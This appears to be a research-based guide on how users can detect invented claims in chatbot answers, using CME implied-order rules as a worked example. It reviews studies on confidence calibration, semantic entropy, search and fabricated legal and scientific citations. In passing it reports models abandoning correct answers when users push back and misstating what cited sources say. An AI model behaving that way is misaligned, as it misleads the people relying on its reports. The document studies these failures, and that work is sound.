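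This is to be expected from ordinary language. A model may be uncertain whether to write "two" or "ten", but the next words are likely to be "price levels" either way. A monitor that looked only for uncertain words would therefore have to catch the invention exactly where it began. The stronger model's signal lasts longer, but still only 3 to 5 tokens, or a few words.

Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning, was 28–34% lower for inventions that directly followed another invention than for the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later inventions as first ones.

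Chakrabarti also used the disagreement to sort tokens into three states: one in which the models largely agreed, one in which they differed widely, and a "precarious" one with low uncertainty but high risk. The method put unsupported tokens in the state expected for them about 1.7 times as often as it put supported tokens there. If 10% of the tokens in an answer were unsupported, a token marked at this ratio would have only about a 16% chance of being unsupported. That might help a program choose which claims to check, but it would not justify deleting them.

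An intervention provides better evidence that these moments matter. When the two models disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti changed the weaker model's probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average disagreement. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. Applying the change only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second claims. The answers stayed almost the same length, so writing less does not explain these reductions.

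These reductions come from the best setting for each model, so a setting chosen in advance may achieve smaller ones. The intervention uses the stronger model's probabilities to decide which words to make less likely, so the results show that outside guidance can interrupt a series of inventions, but not that a model could do so alone.

For implied orders, the need for a stronger model is a serious limitation. A model that never learned CME's number of price levels is not useful for checking another model's guess, even if it is much larger. Both might produce "ten" because they learned from the same common material. Developers of the most capable models would also struggle to find a stronger one for comparison, and a user who sees only the finished text cannot compute δ.

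### Whether the prose shows where the invention begins

No known feature of the prose reliably separates the true part of an answer from the invented part. In the constructed example, the sentence about ImpliedSourceRank has the same tone and confidence as the correct sentence before it. A change from general explanation to exact names and numbers can show where to start checking, but correct technical answers contain them too.

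HalluHard gives direct evidence that a citation does not show whether a claim is fact or invention. The researchers sampled claims with sources attached, and most of those about research and medicine failed when the models had no web search. The failed claims also came without a clear warning, because the benchmark counted statements of uncertainty about a source as abstentions. It was not designed to detect smaller differences in wording, such as whether models use "typically" more often when they are guessing.

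Chakrabarti's results offer indirect evidence. If a model's uncertainty drops within one token of the first invention, the words that follow are easy for the model to predict and may well read as fluently as the rest. But word probabilities don't measure visible style, and neither study asked people to find the boundary. A suitable test would have specialists locate the first false claim in each of a set of long answers, then ask readers to mark where they think it is. Comparing specialist readers with newcomers would show whether any success came from the prose or from knowing the subject.

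## Detecting invention from the model's answers alone

Researchers have measured how well people judge short answers as a whole, but nobody appears to have asked readers to find the first false claim in a long answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across two experiments, 301 people saw either multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also computed each model's confidence from its word probabilities, which the participants could not see.

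They compared the two using AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
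| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, so most of the information in the word probabilities never reached them.

### Why readers miss it

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words across models. The shortest had 9 and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, yet their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Two paragraphs of correct background at the start of an answer about implied orders might likewise make readers trust the invented rule that follows.

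Most participants didn't know the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. They gave the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people may overestimate current chatbots by less. But readers usually can't judge the content of an answer about an obscure specialty, so they have to rely on its presentation.

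The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a similar problem in answers about news. The start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with human checkers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the Open Data Institute's explanation that people follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or trust the system's judgement over their own.

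### What "I'm not sure" does

Readers rely less on answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's".

The effect is much smaller when a full answer follows the phrase. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. One group, for whom some replies began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", agreed with the system 75% of the time and got 73% of the questions right, compared with 81% and 64% for a group that saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal phrases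 such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects on both measures, and those effects could be due to chance.

Expressing doubt did not remove the harm from wrong replies. On the four questions the system got wrong, people who saw no expressions of doubt were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI system and mostly searched the web. Even when a wrong reply opened with "I'm not sure", about half the participants accepted it.

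A warning is useful only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the explanation's wording matched the model's computed confidence. Readers became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones (measured by AUC), and their confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Chatbot users can't match the wording to the computed confidence themselves, so they have to rely on the confidence the model expresses.

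### How well models state their confidence

The usual way to get a confidence figure is to ask for one with the answer, using a prompt such as "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is right." *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning and another quarter precise calculation. Others asked for particular words in well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest were "unknowable", such as a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

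The researchers scored the models with the Brier score, which uses the same squared difference as Damani and colleagues' training reward:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% will be right a quarter of the time, and will score:

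0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. A model can do so even if it answers most questions correctly. For example, one that is right 75% of the time and always states 100% has a Brier score of 0.25, because each wrong answer gets the full penalty of 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

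ffrench-Constant and colleagues' main conclusion is that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin at the top of the ranking, because the most accurate model's Brier score matches the best one to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Scores differ much more lower down, so a user can't assume that a recent model states its confidence well. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

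Of the four types, the questions about particular words are the closest to questions about rarely published facts, since they combine a familiar subject with a detail that few documents repeat. But the options make them easier to assess, because a model that recognises none of the four can state 25%, whereas a model that has to supply the name of a data field has no such starting point. ConfidenceBench therefore doesn't show how well the same models would do on open questions about an exchange.

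Other evidence suggests that they would do worse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, or about 54 conjectures, but it resolved only 9. Predicting success at research is different from judging whether one remembers a fact, but the result shows that a very capable model can be badly overconfident in a field where almost nobody has written down the answers.

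*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is unsurprising, because a confidence figure is generated text and a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. That is too sweeping for current models, since Claude Opus 4.6 gave clearly higher figures for its correct answers than for its wrong ones. The argument is stronger for rare subjects, on which developers have few checked answers to train with. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that people may trust a precise number too much even if the model's figures are accurate on average. Its experiments used only 99 short questions per model.

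### What "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" achieves

Instead of asking for a confidence figure, a user can tell the model to answer only if it is at least 90% confident. OpenAI's preprint on hallucination proposed adding an instruction of this kind to benchmarks, with a matching penalty for errors. For a 90% threshold, the penalty is 9 points for each wrong answer. If a model followed the instruction perfectly, at least 90% of the answers it gave would be right.

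Kalai and colleagues tested four models in the *Nature* paper, and the results were far from this. With a stated penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero. A score of zero requires nine correct answers for every wrong one, so fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right. For example, a model that answered 40 out of 100 questions and got 34 right would score 34 − 6 × 9 = −20, with 85% of its answers correct.

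The instruction is still worth using, because it generally made the models abstain more often and takes only one sentence to add. But an answer that passes the threshold is less than 90% likely to be right, and the gap could be larger on subjects where the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. A model with no signal that a rule is missing will answer regardless of the threshold.

### Repeating the question in fresh conversations

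Another approach compares several of the model's answers instead of relying on its assessment of its own accuracy. If a model has retained a fact, it should give the same answer each time, whereas an invented detail is likely to vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced a test based on this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3 write 238 short passages about people, then 20 more about each person. They treated a sentence in the first passage as suspect if the other passages about that person did not support it.

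The best version of SelfCheckGPT used a language model to compare each sentence with the other passages. It scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding sentences with errors, on a measure that combines the share of those sentences it found with the share of its flagged sentences that did contain errors. The high score partly reflects how common errors were, since 73% of the sentences contained one and random selection would have scored 73.0. At picking out the accurate sentences, it scored 67.1, compared with 27.0 for random selection.

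Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same group if each one implied the other. "Two" and "CME publishes two levels" would be in the same group, despite the different wording. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

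semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With the natural logarithm, ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten that all differ in meaning have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The main version of the method also weights answers by their word probabilities, but simple counting requires only the text.

> **Constructed example (not the output of any model)**
>
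> In ten replies on how many implied price levels CME publishes, the answer was "ten" four times, "five" three times, "two" twice and "three" once. In ten replies on how CME ranks an implied order against ordinary orders at the same price, the answer was "by time of arrival" nine times and "behind ordinary orders" once.

The groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)

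= 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats

The groups of 9 and 1 give:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 nats

The high value for the number of levels is a correct sign that the model doesn't know the number. A majority vote would not have helped, because the most common answer, "ten", is wrong and the correct one comes third. The low value for the queue rule wrongly suggests that the model knows the rule, since nine of those ten replies are wrong.

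Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUC was 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a correct one in about 79% of random pairs. Ordinary entropy, which counts a different wording as a different answer, averaged 0.69. Later work also supports the basic idea. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI asked models each question 100 times. Answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview the frequency of an answer was roughly equal to its accuracy. The models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage, so on this test the frequency of an answer was a better guide to its accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

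Fewer than ten replies can expose an invented answer that varies from reply to reply. If the shares in the constructed example were the model's true probabilities, the chance of three replies all agreeing on the number of levels would be 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³, or 10%. For the queue rule, it would be 73%.

Each repetition needs a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, because within one conversation the model's input includes its first answer and the second is not independent of it. Asking about one claim at a time also helps. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was lower for an invention that followed another invention, and Farquhar and colleagues handled biographies by turning each claim into separate questions. The question should not contain the detail being tested. For example, "Which field in CME's feed ranks implied orders?" is a fair test of the made-up field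 name ImpliedSourceRank, whereas "What does ImpliedSourceRank do?" supplies the name, so the model only has to explain it.

A model's answers can disagree even when none of them is invented. Asked repeatedly what PGGB stands for, a model could give each of its two real expansions at different times, and its answers about "the exchange" could vary because the user didn't say which exchange they meant.

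### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Semantic entropy detects errors that depend on chance. Farquhar and colleagues say it is not meant for cases where training has led a model to give the same wrong answer consistently.

Such cases are common. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 44 wrong answers per 100 questions, and roughly 14 of those survived a check against a second attempt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but at least as many consistent ones. All four types of detection method they tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore become harder to find by repeating the question.

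How well repetition works on a rare subject probably depends on the kind of detail. An invented field name or section number should vary from answer to answer because it has many plausible alternatives. Wrong answers also varied between GPT-5 versions in Li's tests. A queue rule has few plausible alternatives, so a model that borrows the rule for share trading could give it every time. None of these studies tested borrowed rules directly, but a user should trust repetition least when checking such rules.

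Answers are also more likely to agree by chance when there are few options. A model that answered a yes-or-no question at random would give five identical replies one time in 16.

Changing the question can expose some consistent errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a model may repeat a wrong answer to a question but answer differently when the question is reworded. The researchers compared answers across several rewordings and across models, and found errors that repeating the same question missed. For implied orders, a user could ask for the general queue rule in one conversation. In another, they could describe an ordinary offer that arrives after an implied offer at the same price, and ask which trades first. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. If the model uses the share-market rule instead of CME's in both conversations, the answers will agree but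 both will be wrong.

### Asking a second model

A model from another company may invent different answers, because its weights and some of its training data are different. Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors often did differ between models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models, found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

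The difference greatly affects how much evidence agreement provides. If two models each have an independent 40% chance of knowing a rule, they are both right 16% of the time and both wrong 36% of the time.

| Chance that two wrong models give the same answer | Both wrong and in agreement | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 82% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 43% |

The first row may be closer to the truth for an obscure number with many plausible values. The second row may be closer for a rule that both models could carry over from share trading, or that both learned from the same mistaken page. Some of the few public texts on implied orders confuse bids with offers, so two models trained on the same text could make the same error.

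Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one is wrong, and the user knows which claim to look up.

### Answers that change from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeated questions over a much longer period, putting the same 22 to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation on sensitive civic topics such as voter identification and asylum support.

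Other answers changed even though the facts had not. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. A person who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was correct or outdated. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots gave both kinds of answer in the same confident tone.

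Most of the errors in these accounts are outdated facts or faulty reasoning rather than inventions. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber reports that Gemini had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526, but that total also included 1 August, so the result covered one day too many.

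A change between days is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact than different answers from repeated sampling, because new search results or a software update can also change the answer. Still, if a chatbot's answer about an exchange rule changes overnight and the exchange has announced nothing, the user has good reason to check both versions.

Full Fact also found that several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom on questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Repeating the question would not reveal this weakness. A model could similarly present a CME rule as a rule of futures markets in general. Asking about the same rule at ICE in a new conversation might bring out the difference, although the model could also invent its answer about ICE.

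### Other questions a user can try

A user could **ask about an invented term**, such as how CME applies "mirror-leg priority", which was made up for this example. If the model explains the term, it does not reliably detect when it lacks information about the subject. Researchers have tested this method more thoroughly than the others below. Jung and Gonen tried it on 21 models, and their results suggest several refinements.

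The question should assume the term is real instead of asking whether it exists. Questions about what a term is used for, how it got its name or what it resembles produced more invented answers than questions about a date or place. The user should also ask about a common real term, because some of the models that rejected invented terms most often also declined more questions about real concepts. Names of events and works may need separate tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely accepted an invented technical term when asked directly whether it existed, but failed to abstain for 29% of invented names.

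Passing this test is weak evidence that a model won't invent answers about real subjects. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on fabricated works than on obscure real ones, so a model that rejects "mirror-leg priority" may still invent an answer about CME's real priority rule. With web search on, the model may reject the term only because the search finds nothing.

**A user can ask the model who wrote a source it cited.** Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked models several times, in separate conversations, who wrote a work that the model had cited. Models often gave inconsistent authors for invented works and accurate ones for real works. For the made-up *Implied Matching Handbook*, a user might get a different author each time. The question tests only whether the source exists,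 so it would not detect the many claims in HalluHard that cited a real paper that did not support them.

**Asking "Are you sure?"** is easy but gives misleading results. When Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers in *Are You Sure?*, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. A model may apologize or change its answer because the user seems to disagree, so neither response shows that the first answer was wrong. Newer models may behave differently, but asking a neutral question in a new conversation avoids the problem.

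**Reversing the premise.** A user can ask in one conversation why implied bids trade against implied offers at CME, and in another why they do not. Under CME's rule they do not, so a model that has learned the rule should reject the first question's premise and accept the second's. A model that explains both is following the wording of the question. Jung and Gonen found that models invent more when a question assumes a false premise, which indirectly supports this test, but no published study seems to have measured how well this pair of questions separates learned rules from invented ones. The test would fail for a rule borrowed from elsewhere, because a model that accepted the false premise and rejected the true one would be just as consistent as a model that had learned CME's rule.

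**Asking for the exception to a rule** is another probe that seems to be untested. A model may have retained a general rule but not its exceptions, which fewer documents mention. If it names a different exception in each conversation, it is probably inventing them. However, the question itself may make invention more likely, because it implies that an exception exists and pushes the model towards rarer information. For example, CME's rule that ordinary orders trade before implied orders at the same price has an exception for pro-rata markets, which follow a different procedure. A model that names pro-rata markets every time may well have retained the rule, but someone who doesn't already know the answer still needs CME's documentation to confirm it.

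## Checking answers against documents, arithmetic and data

A chatbot with web search can look for CME's documentation, or a user can paste it into the conversation. The model then no longer depends only on what it retained from training. Its answer can still be wrong if the right page doesn't exist, the search doesn't find it, the software doesn't pass on the relevant part, or the model reports that part inaccurately.

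### What search and supplied documents change

The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each. Software opens some of these pages and converts them to text, often keeping only the passages closest in meaning to the question. The software adds the passages to the model's input, and the model predicts its answer from the question and the passages. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

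Adding a passage found by search to a model's input can greatly change its word probabilities, though its weights stay the same. For example, a model asked how many implied price levels CME publishes might give "two" a probability of 2% without search and 95% with a passage that contains the answer (both percentages are invented).

Supplying a document removes the need to search for one. In Hu and colleagues' test involving similar scientists, most models made no errors when the prompt contained both people's profiles. Those profiles were short and contained the deciding fact, but a user with a 300-page manual may not know which chapter to supply.

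Each step can fail. If an exchange explains a rule only to its members, no public page contains the explanation. A search will still return pages on related subjects, and the model may answer from those or from its weights.

The search may also miss a page that exists. CME Group's main page on implied orders lists six basic rules, including the one on time priority, but does not give the number of price levels the exchange publishes. That number is on a page about the data feed, where CME Group calls the implied book "2-deep". If the search found only the main page, the model would have to guess the number.

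Sometimes the software passes on only part of a page. Traders can still trade against implied bids that CME has stopped publishing, but CME states this only at the end of a sentence in its rule. A snippet that ended halfway through that sentence would seem to show that the bids no longer exist. PDFs cause a similar problem. Fan and colleagues observed that the models they tested could not open PDFs directly from search results, although many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

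Finally, the model may misreport a page it has found. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model describing the SimpleQA benchmark cites the right paper with the right details, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

### Search results in HalluHard

Fan and colleagues ran two of their models with and without web search. On the research questions, search greatly reduced reference failures (missing or misidentified sources). It also reduced content failures (sources that do not support the claim), but by very different amounts. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

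| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Claims that cite a correctly identified source without its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails or its source does not support it, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the hallucination rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source but are not supported by it. For GPT-5.2 with search, this share is 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2%, almost the same as without search, even though search gave the model real sources for many more of its claims.

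A user who checks only that a source exists would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. Among claims with a correctly identified source, 49% of GPT-5.2's (46.2 ÷ 93.6) and 24% of Claude's (22.6 ÷ 93.0) were not supported by that source. To catch these errors, someone has to open the source and look for the passage that supports the claim.

Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. They suggest this explains the difference in content failures, since a model can read an encyclopedia page more easily than a PDF. If so, Claude's advantage may be smaller on subjects that encyclopedias do not cover, such as the matching rules of an exchange.

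Search did not help equally in every field:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, are small enough to be chance, but they still show that turning on search does not guarantee an improvement. Legal research products that retrieve documents before answering also hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found rates of 17–33%.

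The HalluHard figures depend on an automated judge that finds and interprets the sources itself. Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from the research questions, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of those about content. An older checker that reads only search snippets agreed with them on 81.8% of content decisions. Software can therefore confirm that a source exists more reliably than it can confirm that the source supports a claim.

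### Whether newer models still need search

Both models in this comparison date from late 2025, and no equivalent test seems to exist for models released since mid-2026. Newer models may have less to gain in one respect, because invented academic references had nearly disappeared in the analysis that UA.News reported. But that analysis reused published prompts, so developers may have fixed those particular failures.

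Results from law are less encouraging. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against two legal databases. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify. These results are a reason not to assume steady progress, but they don't measure current models, since GPT-5.1 is now an older one.

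Search probably still helps current models with rare facts, because without it even Claude Fable 5.1 fails to correctly answer about a third of the questions in AA-Omniscience. Nobody seems to have measured how often the latest models misreport the pages they find.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Some lawyers file invented citations even though a judge or opposing counsel may look up every case they cite. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about such filings. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

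The list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In one of the best-known, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

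In a more recent case, the lawyer had even clearer warning. A law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotes in a draft that the lawyer had written with Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotes that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

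Most people on the list are not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of these lawyers had used products made for the legal profession. The counts are good evidence that some lawyers skip the check, but we can't tell from them what share do, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

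The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But some of the decline may come from delays in recording cases, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the whole fourth-quarter count, so at least 33 of the added cases belonged to earlier periods.

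Many errors in the filings concern real cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. Checking that the case exists would miss the second group and probably much of the third. Both may be more common than these figures suggest, since a court can spot a missing case more easily than a misleading summary.

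Researchers also publish references they cannot have opened, because the cited works do not exist. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates a much higher total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That audit included preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, while Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four databases. These differences may not fully explain the gap, so the rising trend is better established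 than either total. Topaz told *Nature* that wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the increase.

### Finding the exchange's own rule

Three of the claims in the constructed answers about implied orders describe the exchange's choices, so a user has to look for them in its documentation:

| Claim | What CME Group's pages contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time determines an implied order's place in the queue | Implied quantity in futures markets has no time priority | Wrong |
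| CME publishes ten implied price levels | The implied book for each eligible futures contract has two levels | Wrong |
| The field ImpliedSourceRank ranks implied orders | A field called MDEntryType marks implied bids with E and implied offers with F, and the page's examples contain no ranking field | Unsupported |

The last result is weaker than the other two, because a field missing from one page could appear on another. The right place to check is the full list of fields for that message, and the user can reject the name if it isn't there.

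A matching sentence also has to apply to the right case. CME's rule on time priority is explicitly about futures markets, so it does not settle a question about options. The user should check the exchange, the type of product and the date before accepting the rule, and should read the surrounding sentences for exceptions. Searching without the detail the model supplied also helps. A search for "CME implied book depth" could lead to the correct number, whereas "CME ten implied levels" favours pages that contain the wrong one.

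### Recomputing an implied price

Documentation can also contain mistakes. For example, a CME Group page introduces an implied offer as a bid. A reader can resolve the conflict with a short calculation, but not by rereading the page.

In the example, the spread book has an offer of 5 at 50 and the December book has an offer of 5 at 9450. To see what these orders make possible, list the trades and add up the contracts in each month:

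| Trade | September contracts | December contracts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 5 spreads | +5 | −5 | 50 |
| Buy 5 December contracts | 0 | +5 | 9450 |
| Total | +5 | 0 | 9500 |

The December contracts cancel, which leaves five September contracts bought at 9500. A trader can buy September through these orders, so together they form an offer. They cannot form a bid, because that would require someone willing to buy September, and both source orders are offers.

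The same table exposes other mistakes in derivable claims. If any month other than the intended one has a nonzero total, the proposed combination of orders or the quantity is wrong. The implied quantity of 11 in the constructed answer about the September-December spread fails this check.

The user should first confirm how the exchange quotes the spread, because this arithmetic gives the wrong price for CME's Treasury spreads.

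### Comparing a reconstruction with market data

An analyst can test a set of claims together by comparing a reconstructed implied book with the one the exchange published at the same moment.

The analyst first has to restore the published book from the feed's messages. CME Group gives an example with two implied bids:

| Message | Best implied bid | Second implied bid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting book | 100 at 9427.50 | 200 at 9427.00 |
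| Change the second quantity to 90 | 100 at 9427.50 | 90 at 9427.00 |
| Delete the best bid | 90 at 9427.00 | None |
| Add 80 at 9426.50 as the second bid | 90 at 9427.00 | 80 at 9426.50 |

An analyst should compare the books only after the marker that ends each event. Just after the deletion, the analyst would find only one published bid and might wrongly blame the reconstruction.

The example also shows why a missing price is hard to interpret. The bid at 9426.50 may have existed from the start as the third-best price, but the feed shows only the best two. If a reconstruction had already placed it third, the later message would be evidence for the reconstruction.

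| Difference | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The feed has an implied price that the reconstruction lacks | The analyst has missed a source order, a combination of orders or a rule |
| The price matches but the quantity does not | The analyst has missed another combination or used the wrong quantity rule |
| The reconstruction has a third price level | CME publishes only two |
| The reconstruction has an implied bid at or above the implied offer | CME may have stopped publishing the bid |
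| The reconstruction uses a spread with more than one contract in a leg | CME may calculate the price without publishing it |
| The reconstruction has implied prices before trading opens | CME does not provide implied quantity at that time |

If the recording is complete, the differences in the top two rows point to an error in the reconstruction. The other differences could be correct results of CME's rules, or they could hide a real mistake. The comparison can therefore expose an incomplete reconstruction fairly reliably, but it cannot confirm every order in the reconstruction.

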